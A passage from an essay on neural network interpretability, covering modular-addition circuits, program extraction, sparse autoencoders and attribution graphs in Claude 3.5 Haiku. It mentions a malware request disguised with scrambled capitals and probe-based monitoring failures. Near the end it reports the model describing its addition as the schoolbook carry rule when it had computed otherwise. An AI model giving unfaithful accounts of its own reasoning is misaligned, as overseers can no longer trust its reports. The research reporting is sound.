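The psychologist Michael McCloskey argued in 1991 that cognitive scientists needed descriptions of this kind before they could claim to have explained anything. His main example was a network by Seidenberg and McClelland that reads English words aloud and makes many of the same errors as people. Its designers could describe the architecture, the training procedure and the results, but they could not explain in any detail how the trained network distinguishes words that follow the usual pattern, such as *mint*, from exceptions such as *pint*. McCloskey compared this to having a sealed box that reads words as people do, which might be very useful but which nobody would call a theory of reading. He suggested that psychologists use networks as biologists use laboratory animals, as simpler systems to study while developing a theory.

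Mark Seidenberg replied in 1993 that the theory consists of the principles behind the network, and that the network shows what follows from them. People read rare exceptions slowly, but they read common exceptions, such as *have*, almost as quickly as regular words. On his account, training on *mint*, *hint* and *print* shifts the weights towards the short vowel, and *pint* occurs too seldom to offset this, whereas *have* occurs often enough to offset the effect of *gave* and *save*. The same few principles apply to other tasks, and nobody chose them to fit the facts about reading.

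This is a fair defence of networks as explanations, and it does not require listing what each weight does. But it explains why training produces a certain kind of knowledge, and McCloskey wanted to know what that knowledge is. Seidenberg's principles would also apply to the promoter network, but no one could have learned from them that the network makes no use of the DNA's twist.

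## 2022 to 2026: small networks translated into algorithms

McCloskey had asked what a trained network knows and how it came to know it. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) came close to a full answer for one small network. The network adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113. Given 50 and 70, for example, it should answer 7, because 120 is 7 more than 113. People do the same kind of sum when they work out that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 o'clock ends at 1.

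The network is a transformer, the type of network used in current language models. It turns each input number into a list of 128 values, called an embedding. An attention step combines the embeddings of the two numbers, and the result passes through 512 hidden units to 113 outputs. Each output is the score of one possible answer, and the network's answer is the one with the highest score. A network of this size has roughly 226,000 weights. Each number has its own input unit, so nothing in the input indicates that 6 comes after 5.

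Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, it started getting nearly all the others right too. Researchers call this late improvement grokking.

### Adding on five circles

The network places the numbers around five circles, with different spacing on each. On the circle with frequency k, each number is k/113 of a full turn past the one before. The five frequencies are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, out of 56 possible. At frequency 14, the numbers 0 and 1 are about 45 degrees apart, and the closest neighbours of 0 are 8 and 105.

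The cosine and sine of an angle fix a position on a circle. With w = 2πk/113, the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues described works like this for each frequency:

1. The embedding turns the inputs a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention step and the hidden units combine these to get the position of a + b:
 cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
 sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
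3. For each candidate answer c, the output weights calculate
 cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)
4. The network adds up the results for the five frequencies, and the total is the score of c.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. The correct c therefore gets the maximum on every circle, and any wrong c gets a lower value.

A version with 7 in place of 113 is small enough to work out by hand. Its only possible frequencies are 1, 2 and 3. If a is 5 and b is 4, the correct answer is 2.

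| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 or 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 or 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

The correct answer scores 3 and every other answer scores −0.5. With frequency 1 alone, the correct answer would score 1 and the two answers next to it 0.62, a much smaller lead.

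With 113 numbers, one circle is hardly enough. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 against 1 for the correct one. If all five circles count equally, the same wrong answer scores 1.4 against 5. (The wrong answers do not all tie, as they do in the small example, because the network uses only some of the possible frequencies.)

### Taking the network apart

The network produces 113 scores for each of the 12,769 pairs, or about 1.44 million in all. A sum of five cosines of a + b − c, with one coefficient per frequency, explains 95% of the variation in the scores.

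A good fit could still be a coincidence, so Nanda and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the network and measured its loss, which is lower when the network gives the correct answer a higher probability. Random guessing would give a loss of about 4.7.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 hidden units with formulas that use a single frequency each | 0.00000025 |
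| Keep only the ten directions in the hidden layer that carry the five cosines and five sines | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |
| Replace all the scores with the sum of five cosines | 0.00000005 |

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also made the loss much worse, while removing any other frequency did no harm.

These tests are strong evidence that the network relies on the five circles. In two of them the loss fell, so the simplified network did slightly better than the original. Nanda and colleagues reasonably took this as confirmation, but it also means that the original does something the formula leaves out. The rules that researchers extracted from networks in the 1990s also matched the task better than they matched the network.

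Nanda and colleagues also tracked how the algorithm developed during training. For about the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its examples and did not use the five frequencies. Between then and pass 9,400, it gradually built up the circles, with no visible change in its accuracy. After that, it discarded what it had memorised, and its answers to new pairs improved abruptly. Training included a penalty on large weights, and without this penalty or something similar, the network never did more than memorise.

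So whether a network has a short description can depend on how long it has trained. At pass 1,400 this network apparently stored thousands of separate sums, but by pass 14,000 it had an algorithm that fits on a few lines. Its architecture hadn't changed, and it had answered the training examples correctly throughout.

### Two algorithms or one

Nanda and colleagues found much the same thing in other small transformers. But in *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported that a modest change in design could lead to a different algorithm. They trained networks to add modulo 59, some with normal attention and some with attention fixed to treat the inputs equally. Both kinds could learn to place the numbers on circles. Zhong and colleagues named two methods of adding them, the Clock and the Pizza. The Clock adds the two numbers' angles, which requires multiplying values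 for one number by values for the other. Normal attention makes this possible. The networks with fixed attention used the Pizza instead, which takes the point halfway between the two numbers.

A clock face shows why halfway points are useful. The point halfway between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the point halfway between 12 and 4. Both pairs add up to 4 on the clock. The numbers 7 and 9 also add up to 4, and their halfway point lies in the direction of 8, at the other end of the same line through the centre. Each sum has its own line, and the network has to determine which line the halfway point is closest to. The regions closest to each line look like slices of pizza.

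The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The halfway point for 11 and 5 is the centre of the clock, and so is the halfway point for 12 and 6, although the sums are different. This weakness appears in the formula for the scores:

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The second part is the Clock's score, and the first part shrinks to zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. In one network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from each circle, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. Using several circles compensated for the weak scores when a and b were nearly opposite, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The network's accuracy was 32.8% with a single circle and 91.4% with three.

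Two networks can therefore give the same answers but calculate them differently, which had been only a theoretical worry about networks that learn the past tense. Zhong and colleagues also found networks that seemed to fit neither method, with the numbers arranged along a line or a more complicated curve. Only 34.31% of the single-layer transformers they trained passed their strict test for circles, and at most 12% of the deeper ones did. They left the other arrangements for later work, so in 2023 even this simple task had solutions that nobody had described.

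McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proposed a description that covers Clock networks, Pizza networks and plain networks without attention. It is based on the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders, each of which narrows the possibilities. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13.

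Since 113 is prime, it can't be split up like this exactly, but circles can do nearly the same job. Suppose the correct answer is 50. The numbers closest to 50 on the frequency-14 circle are 34, 42, 58 and 66, and on the frequency-42 circle they are 7, 15, 85 and 93. A hidden unit that responds to one neighbourhood and a hidden unit that responds to the other have only 50 in common. (Real units have wider neighbourhoods with soft edges, so the network needs more than two frequencies.)

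McCracken and colleagues showed mathematically that the number of frequencies required grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained followed this pattern. They could also replace hidden units with simple waves without reducing accuracy, across a wide range of architectures and training settings. The description is general partly because it does not specify how a network computes its neighbourhoods. McCracken and colleagues did not know why adding a layer or a trainable embedding makes a network use so few frequencies.

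Later that year, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argued in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that Clock and Pizza networks were not different. They looked at the totals arriving at the hidden units in hundreds of networks and in a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. The totals in the Clock network formed the same flat disc as in a Pizza network, the shape that results from adding two points on a circle. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

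If they are right, step 2 of the algorithm above is wrong about what attention does, though the network still starts from circles and ends with cosines of a + b − c. Part of the disagreement may arise because Nanda and colleagues fitted formulas to the activations of the hidden units, whereas the later researchers fitted them to the totals before each unit sets negative values to zero. That operation can turn a sum of waves into something that contains products of waves, so both fits could be accurate. Even with access to every weight, researchers needed several years to get this far with so small a network.

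### From weights to Python

Analyzing the modulo-113 network took a lot of manual work. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the whole process for small recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time. Their system, MIPS, first searches for the smallest network that does a task perfectly, then simplifies its weights and, like the extraction methods of the 1990s, turns it into a finite-state machine. Finally, it checks whether the machine's states correspond to whole numbers or to bits (0s and 1s), searches for the shortest formulas that link them, and writes the result as a Python program.

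One network learned to add binary numbers. Its hidden activations fell into four tight clusters, which MIPS matched to the four combinations of two bits, the digit to write down and the carry. The resulting program looks at the two current digits and the previous carry. It writes a 1 if an odd number of the three are 1s, and carries a 1 if at least two are. Children learn the same method at school for ordinary numbers, so this trained network can be described in the concepts of the task, although nobody built that description into it.

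Whether a reader can understand a program also depends on how it is written. For a network that adds up the last five numbers in a list, the system without its simplifying steps produced a program with lines such as "next_a = -b+c+190", which a reader can't easily interpret. With those steps, it produced a program that behaves identically but clearly stores the last five numbers and adds them. One of the steps is the change of basis that Smolensky had used to derive exact laws for patterns in linear networks.

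MIPS succeeded on 32 of 62 tasks. It could handle addition modulo 3 but not modulo 4 through 8, and it failed to produce programs for finding the largest number so far or checking whether brackets balance. All of these tasks have short algorithms, and Michaud and colleagues had excluded every task that their networks could not learn perfectly, so the failures reflect the extraction method more than the networks. In some cases the activations were too noisy for MIPS to identify the states exactly, and in others the network stored information as a continuous quantity, which a finite-state machine cannot represent.

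Michaud and colleagues counted a task as solved if the program always gave the right output, but a correct program does not necessarily describe a network. The language model GPT-4 Turbo wrote correct programs for 30 of the tasks from a few examples, without examining any network. There is more reason to think the MIPS programs describe their networks, because the system derived them from the networks' hidden states, but the test does not show that a network and its program would still agree on much longer lists.

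Other researchers have designed networks that are easier to translate. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, explain that ordinary transformers are hard to convert because they encode features in overlapping directions. Their Discrete Transformer keeps its quantities separate. Attention can only copy values, and each small group of hidden units does arithmetic, typically on two values. Training gradually turns soft choices about which values to use into definite ones. They report results comparable to those of MIPS on the tasks both methods can attempt, and their method also works with continuous quantities. It builds on earlier designs called Transformer Programs, which other researchers extended in 2025.

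RuleNet used a similar strategy in 1991. Like RuleNet's rules, these programs are much weaker evidence about what a network learns when nobody pushes it towards a form that is easy to write down.

### A third vocabulary

Smolensky expected that exact descriptions of a network would generally be tractable only at the subconceptual level of units, activations and weights. Descriptions at the conceptual level would be approximations.

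The modular addition network has a useful description, in terms of positions on circles, that belongs to neither level. The rule "add the numbers and take the remainder" is conceptual and predicts nearly every answer, but it doesn't describe how the network reaches the answer or how it scores the other 112 candidates. A list of weights and equations predicts all the scores but explains very little. The circle description accounts for most of the scores with five frequencies and five coefficients, compared with about 226,000 weights. It isn't conceptual, because hardly anyone thinks about cosines when adding two numbers. It also doesn't describe individual units, because each position on a circle is a pattern over many units, and no single unit stands for a number or a circle.

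A defender of Smolensky could call the circles subconceptual because they are patterns of activation described mathematically, and he did hope that a few principles at that level would explain a lot of behaviour. I think this stretches his terms. The patterns in his examples stood for familiar concepts such as coffee, and the exact laws he had in mind connected individual units. If "subconceptual" covers any mathematical description of activations, however short, the thesis no longer implies that a network's knowledge is hard to state, only that people may have to learn new terms to state it.

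Anyone who can read a clock understands addition on one circle with the numbers in their usual order, so someone could make the opposite objection, that the circles are conceptual. But the network uses five circles at once, and on one of them 0 sits between 8 and 105. Nobody adds that way in everyday life. A mathematician would still recognise the method immediately, so the line between everyday and technical concepts depends on who draws it.

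The claim that there is no short description is false, at least for this network, if a close approximation is good enough. The claim that there is no exact conceptual description still holds, but for a different reason from the one Smolensky gave. He thought that a description that didn't use everyday concepts had to be given in terms of individual units.

### From arithmetic to language

Researchers picked modular addition because they already knew it had a short solution. A network trained on 30% of the pairs that gets nearly all the others right must have found some regularity, and mathematicians had long understood the regularities in this task. Michaud and colleagues likewise chose tasks they thought a recurrent network could solve. These studies show that training can find a compact algorithm when one exists, but they cannot show that one exists for everything people know about a language.

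Marr suspected that language might have no such algorithm. A speaker has to know that the past tense of *go* is *went*, because nothing else in English predicts it. A network could learn a short procedure for regular verbs and still need a long list of irregular ones. The length of its description would then depend on how much of English has to be listed. A language model's task also has no single correct answer, since many words could come next in most sentences. Nanda and colleagues noted that larger models use more circuits and that their own methods would need to be automated to scale up.

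In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) tried to reproduce the attention heads of real language models with Python programs. An attention head is a part of a transformer that determines how much each word draws on the words around it. Hayes and colleagues showed examples of each head's behaviour to another language model, which wrote programs to reproduce them. They measured how much the best program's attention pattern overlapped with the head's real one. On simple children's stories, the average overlap was 69% for GPT-2 and 79% for the larger Llama-3B.

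They also replaced heads in the models with the programs. Doing this for a quarter of the heads, starting with the best matches, raised perplexity (a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word) by as little as 16%. This is encouraging for describing language models with rules, but many of the best-matched heads mostly attend to the first word of the text, and in one of the models, removing the first heads to be replaced did no more harm than replacing them. The best program for a head was usually one the system had written for a different head.

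The programs reproduce only which tokens an attention head attends to. The original weights still determine what information the head passes on and how the rest of the network uses it, and those weights could contain most of the model's knowledge of English.

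## 2020 to 2026: features and circuits in language models

An attention head moves information between words as patterns of activation. To find out what a language model knows, researchers have to work out what these patterns stand for, and single units are the obvious place to start. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues described units in an image network that responded to car windows and to wheels. These units fed another that responded to whole cars, through weights that favoured windows at the top of the picture and wheels at the bottom. Olah and colleagues called a connected group like this a circuit. But one unit in the same network responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

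Most units in language models are of the second kind, as Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues explain in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Smolensky's hypothesis 8b, that concepts are patterns over many units, predicts this. Researchers who wanted to describe language models therefore had to look for such patterns.

### More features than units

A layer with two units has room for only two perpendicular directions. If each feature has its own perpendicular direction, a layer can represent no more features than it has units. Superposition is the idea that networks represent more features than this by using directions that aren't all perpendicular.

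Take two units and three features, with directions 120 degrees apart:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

One can measure how much of a feature is present by multiplying the layer's state by the feature's direction, number by number, adding the results, and treating a negative total as zero. If only A is present, the state is (1, 0). The totals are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, so the measurements are 1, 0 and 0, which is exactly right. If A and B are both present, the state is (0.5, 0.87), and the totals are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The right two features are detected, but at half strength. If all three are present, they cancel to (0, 0), the same state as when none is present.

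Superposition therefore works well for features that rarely occur together. Most properties of text are like this, since any one sentence covers only a few of the many possible subjects. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues showed that small artificial networks learn to use superposition when their features are rare enough.

### Recovering the features

Someone who inspects a trained model sees states such as (0.5, 0.87) and does not know the directions A, B and C. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to find them. It turns the model's state x into a much longer list of feature strengths f, then rebuilds the state from that list:

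f = max(0, Ex + b)

x̂ = Df

Here E and D are tables of weights, b sets a threshold for each feature, and each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts all of these to make the following quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on the total strength of the features, which keeps most of them at zero. λ sets the balance between the two. Designers usually fix the length of each direction, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long. Nobody specifies the features in advance. Researchers label each feature, for example "Texas", after reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

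In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a related network called a cross-layer transcoder. An autoencoder rebuilds the state it receives, whereas a transcoder takes the input to a layer of hidden units and tries to reproduce the layer's output. Its features can then replace the hidden units. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also contribute to the outputs of later layers. The team's largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, has 30 million features. On average, 235 of them are active for each token (a word or part of a word).

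These features fit hypothesis 8b well. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda noted in 2024 that a typical feature combines "extremely many neurons". Smolensky had no way to list the patterns in a trained network, so he had to invent his coffee example. Researchers can now list millions of patterns, name many of them and change their strength to see the effect.

### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with *Austin*. It could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or it could first work out that Dallas is in Texas. To find out which, Lindsey and colleagues built an attribution graph, which shows how the features active on a single prompt affect one another. Each connection is labelled with the strength of the first feature multiplied by the weight between it and the second. They then discarded features with little influence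 on the answer and grouped similar ones by hand.

The graph contained both routes. In the longer one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word *capital* activated features that make the model more likely to name a capital. The Texas and capital-naming features together activated features for saying *Austin*. A direct route from Dallas to Austin operated alongside it.

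Because the graph describes the transcoder, which only imitates the model, Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions on the model itself.

| Change to the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Inhibit the Dallas features | Texas features weaken, "say a capital" features hardly change, and the model names other state capitals |
| Inhibit the *capital* features | "Say a capital" features weaken and Texas features hardly change |
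| Inhibit the "say a capital" features | The model gives an answer that is not a capital |
| Inhibit the Texas features and activate California features | The model answers *Sacramento* |

The California features came from the same prompt with *Oakland* in place of *Dallas*. Swapping them in gave the most convincing result, since a model that relied only on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not be expected to answer *Sacramento*. The inhibition tests need more care, because the researchers inhibited a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal value, which is a bigger change than switching it off. Their technique also guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard changes in the model's answers as the best evidence.

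The two-step route is not unique to Claude. According to *ADAG* (2026), Arora and colleagues found very similar steps in Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta. *ADAG* also automates the labelling and grouping of features, which researchers used to do by hand.

The experiment nearly answers the Inspector Clouseau question of whether a particular belief contributed to a particular conclusion. It shows that an internal state for Texas contributed to the answer. But Texas is a concept, and the relevant belief is that Dallas is in Texas. If anything in the model corresponds to that belief, it is the connection from the Dallas features to the Texas features. Lindsey and colleagues changed the features at both ends but not the connection itself.

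### How much the method explains

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

One reason is reconstruction error. With 30 million features, the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku still had a normalised error of 21.7%. A transcoder with 10 million features had an error of about 11.5% on a small research model with 18 layers. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced that model's hidden units with the transcoder's features, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. The test was fairly demanding because they had left out prompts that the model answered with more than 80% confidence.

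The researchers add error nodes to a graph to supply whatever the features fail to reproduce. An error node can influence later features, but the graph doesn't show where the node's own value comes from. When someone used scrambled capitals to disguise a request for malware, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace why Claude refused.

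The graphs also take the model's attention patterns as given. If a text mentions *Aunt Sally* and later breaks off after *Aunt*, the model predicts *Sally*. The graph traces this prediction to the earlier *Sally*, but doesn't show that the attention heads selected that word because it followed *Aunt*. Hayes and colleagues' Python programs roughly describe how attention heads make such selections, but nobody has yet combined the two kinds of description into a complete account of a language model.

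Even an incomplete graph can be too big to understand. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, and pruning it further leaves out more of the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score for a prompt in which the model completes an acronym. The score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features that remain in the graph.

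| Nodes in the graph | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Towell and Shavlik's choice between short rules and faithful ones arises here too, and even the longest of these graphs covers just one prompt.

A general description of the model would need the whole dictionary of features. Even if the model's state at each layer were a list of only 1,000 numbers, 30 million features would take at least 60 billion numbers, because each feature needs one such list for its input and at least one for its output. The dictionary makes the model easier to understand because few features are active at a time, but it is not a short description.

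### Features that split

If the model has a feature for outputting the word *during*, that feature should be active whenever the model is about to output the word. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with *during*. Each relevant feature was active on only some of the prompts, and none was active on all twelve. Features also became more specific as the dictionary of features grew.

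Feature splitting looks a lot like Smolensky's coffee example, in which the pattern for coffee changes with its context. But the resemblance may be misleading, because the method used to find features can itself cause splitting.

In the example of three features in two units, the state is (0.5, 0.87) when A and B are both present. An autoencoder with features for A and B needs each at strength 1 to rebuild this state, for a total strength of 2. With a spare feature pointing in the direction (0.5, 0.87), it can rebuild the same state with a total of 1. The penalty is therefore lower with a separate feature for "A and B together", although the model has only combined two features it already had.

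The same thing can happen on a larger scale. Eight features are enough to represent four colours and four shapes, with two active for any coloured shape. A larger dictionary can use sixteen features, one for each combination, so that only one has to be active at a time. An autoencoder may also lose the general feature. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for American cities except New York and Los Angeles, which have their own features.

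So the twelve prompts do not show whether the model represents *during* in many ways or the dictionary has split a single representation into several features. Both could be true. Lindsey and colleagues deal with splitting by grouping related features, as they did for Texas. One feature in that group responds to law and government in Texas, which has little to do with where Dallas is. Treating the group as a single item is an approximation, and Smolensky would have said the same about treating coffee as a single item.

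Models may represent some things using more than one direction. The network that adds modulo 113 places numbers on circles, and specifying a position on a circle takes two directions, one for the cosine and one for the sine. No single feature gets steadily stronger as the position moves around the circle. A method limited to single directions can only divide the circle into arcs and assign a feature to each.

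Similarly, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that small groups of directions in language models encode a number's size and its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. The models could still do much of the arithmetic with only these directions. Ameisen and colleagues accept that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation, and that some of the less important ones could be artefacts of the circles.

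### Rules or weighted sums

Addition is also the task most likely to reveal rules in a language model. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates that the answer is near 92. Another set tracks the last digits. One feature in this second set responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes answers that end in 5. Together, the two sets lead to 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

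This feature is like an entry in the addition table that children memorise, and there is a mathematical reason for the model to have such entries. A feature adds up its inputs, so its total for a sum a + b has the form g(a) + h(b), and it is active if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose we want one feature that is active for every pair of numbers that adds up to 5. It must be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, so g(1) + h(4) and g(2) + h(3) both have to exceed the threshold. But

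[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)]

So at least one of the totals on the right must also exceed the threshold, and the feature will wrongly be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model needs an intermediate step, which the entries in the table provide.

Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for 6 and 9 was also active outside arithmetic problems, for example in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. Since one mechanism handles these different cases, Claude passes Davies's test for at least some tacit knowledge of the rule that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5.

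The rule only adds support for some answers, as do the features that estimate size. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had kept the rough size and added 9 to 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for 9 should have given 92, since 6 and 6 make 12, but the model answered 91. They concluded that the model combines several heuristics and does not follow "a coherent procedural program".

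The difference between a rule and a weighted sum is clearer in medical questions. A symbolic program can infer possible meningitis directly from a fever and a stiff neck. When Claude considered a patient with these symptoms, its features for a stiff neck activated features for meningitis, which made the model more likely to ask about a rash.

Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude handled the case of a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, a headache and pain below the ribs. Her symptoms activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and the model suggested asking about her vision. Inhibiting those features made it suggest asking about loss of appetite, a symptom of the other illness it had represented, a disorder of the bile system. Each detail of the case added something to the total for pre-eclampsia, with pregnancy contributing most, blood pressure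 next and the rest much less, whereas a production's conditions either match or do not.

In an attribution graph, the total input to a feature t is

h_t = Σ_s a_s w_st

where a_s is the strength of an earlier feature s and w_st is the weight from s to t. This is the same kind of sum that a single unit computes, with features in place of units. A list of features and circuits is therefore not a set of rules. It is a new vocabulary, in which many of the words are familiar but the interactions are still numerical. A statement such as "if the state is Texas and the question asks for a capital, say *Austin*" summarises the largest terms in some of these sums.

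The familiar words used to label features can also be misleading. Ameisen and colleagues say their labels are usually much too coarse to predict exactly when a feature will be active. They first thought that a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 represented any sum ending in 5. They corrected the mistake only because they could test every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, whereas nobody can test a feature for Texas on every possible input.

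A rule must also apply to many cases, but general statements are hard to extract from the weights between features. With millions of features in superposition, almost every feature is connected to every other, including those it is never active with. For example, many of the strongest connections to a feature for naming games come from features with no clear relation to games. When Ameisen and colleagues considered only the features involved in addition, most of the connections made sense. Features for sums ending in 5 received input from the features for the pairs 6 and 9, and 7 and 8, as a table of rules would require.

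### Whether a complete account is possible

Successes like these have encouraged a much stronger claim, the strong feature hypothesis. It holds that a network's processing consists entirely of operations on features, each with a simple meaning that a person can understand on its own. If that were true, a long enough list of features would describe the network completely.

There are good reasons to doubt that everything a network knows is held in features people can understand. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and the counter's value means nothing to someone who does not know the program. A network could have features like that counter. It could also use knowledge for which it has no feature, just as a pocket calculator adds without a stored rule. A chess program may choose a move after comparing thousands of continuations, without representing its reason for the choice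 anywhere.

It is also unclear when the list of features would be complete. A dictionary may have one feature for all dogs or one for each breed, and nothing about dogs determines which is correct. A dictionary with one feature for every passage in the training text could rebuild the model's state on each of those passages without explaining anything. The experiments still give good support to the weaker claim that networks represent many things as directions.

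Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) state the optimistic view more carefully in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by finding its causes inside the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network can handle new examples only if it has learned some structure in its training data, and that anything with structure has a description shorter than a list of its behaviour. They require an explanation to match the network's activations at every step as well as its answers.

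But a shorter description may be no easier to understand. They point out that a compressed computer file is usually no clearer than the original. They therefore need a further assumption, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that people can understand the algorithms networks use to generalise. They call it a conjecture and argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed without it. The modular addition networks support the conjecture. But it covers only what a network has generalised, and much of what a language model knows may be closer to a list of separate facts.

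Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reject this optimism in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They compare language models to the weather, which meteorologists do not predict by following individual molecules. They think it unlikely that anyone could reduce the behaviour of a large model, whose weights fill terabytes, to a paragraph. If someone could, they argue, a far smaller model should have been enough to produce that behaviour. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for spotting a pedestrian in a picture, programmers would have solved the problem long ago. They add that a summary leaves out unusual cases, where a system's failures are likely to do harm.

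Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from the field's record. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months analysing how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla did one task, but the units they identified performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. In March 2025 the company announced that it was giving this kind of research lower priority. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that its sparse autoencoders had been worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

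That last result is a disappointment for anyone who hoped to monitor a model through its features. It is weaker evidence about how models work, because a dictionary can spread harmful intent over many features, or miss part of it, and still have accurate features for concepts like Texas. Hendrycks and Hiscott consider a more radical explanation, that a model's operations may not rest on a neat set of human concepts at all. Smolensky held a similar view of intuition.

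Their argument from size is strong against a complete description but weaker against useful partial ones. A paragraph can explain how the heart pumps blood without containing everything known about the human body. The argument that simple rules would already be familiar is also hasty, because researchers discovered the modular addition network's short method only by taking the network apart. There may, however, be no such method for recognising pedestrians.

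A commenter on the essay suggested that single features were the wrong unit of analysis. In a small Llama model further trained on Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, 13 of 15 features specific to that training had almost no effect when removed. Some groups of features that tended to be active together had two to seven times the effect of the best single feature. This is an informal report on one model, but it is consistent with the need to group the features for Texas.

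Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather researchers start with large patterns of activity that correspond to traits such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken those patterns directly. This approach does not trace every step of the computation, but it still depends on finding patterns across many units that people can name and alter.

### Sparse weights and words in waiting

In 2025, researchers at OpenAI tried to make the network itself easier to read by training small language models in which most of the weights were zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. They could then isolate small circuits for simple tasks and describe them almost unit by unit. These circuits cover a handful of tasks that the researchers chose, and making the weights sparser also made the models less capable. The circuits are weak evidence about ordinary networks, for the same reason that RuleNet is.

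In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic searched an ordinary language model for content that it is ready to put into words at a given moment, whether or not that content appears in its output. Their method, the Jacobian lens, is named after the Jacobian, a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. They call the representations it finds the J-space.

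According to Gurnee and colleagues, a model can report the contents of the J-space, call them up deliberately and keep them active. It also uses them for the intermediate steps of silent reasoning, and many different later computations can use them. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, place the J-space in a band of intermediate layers. They discussed the work with Anthropic while it was in progress, so their commentary is not fully independent.

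The J-space covers only part of what a model does. Gurnee and colleagues compare it with the small fraction of brain activity that a person can report. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts that fraction with automatic processes such as adjusting one's posture. If the comparison holds, most of a model's processing happens outside the J-space.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's arithmetic fits Smolensky's division between the conscious rule interpreter and the intuitive processor. Asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model gave the rule that people learn at school, saying it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues found that it had instead reached 95 using the same features as before, including the rough estimate of size, which its answer did not mention.

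## 2019 to 2026: symbolic structures fitted to what networks represent

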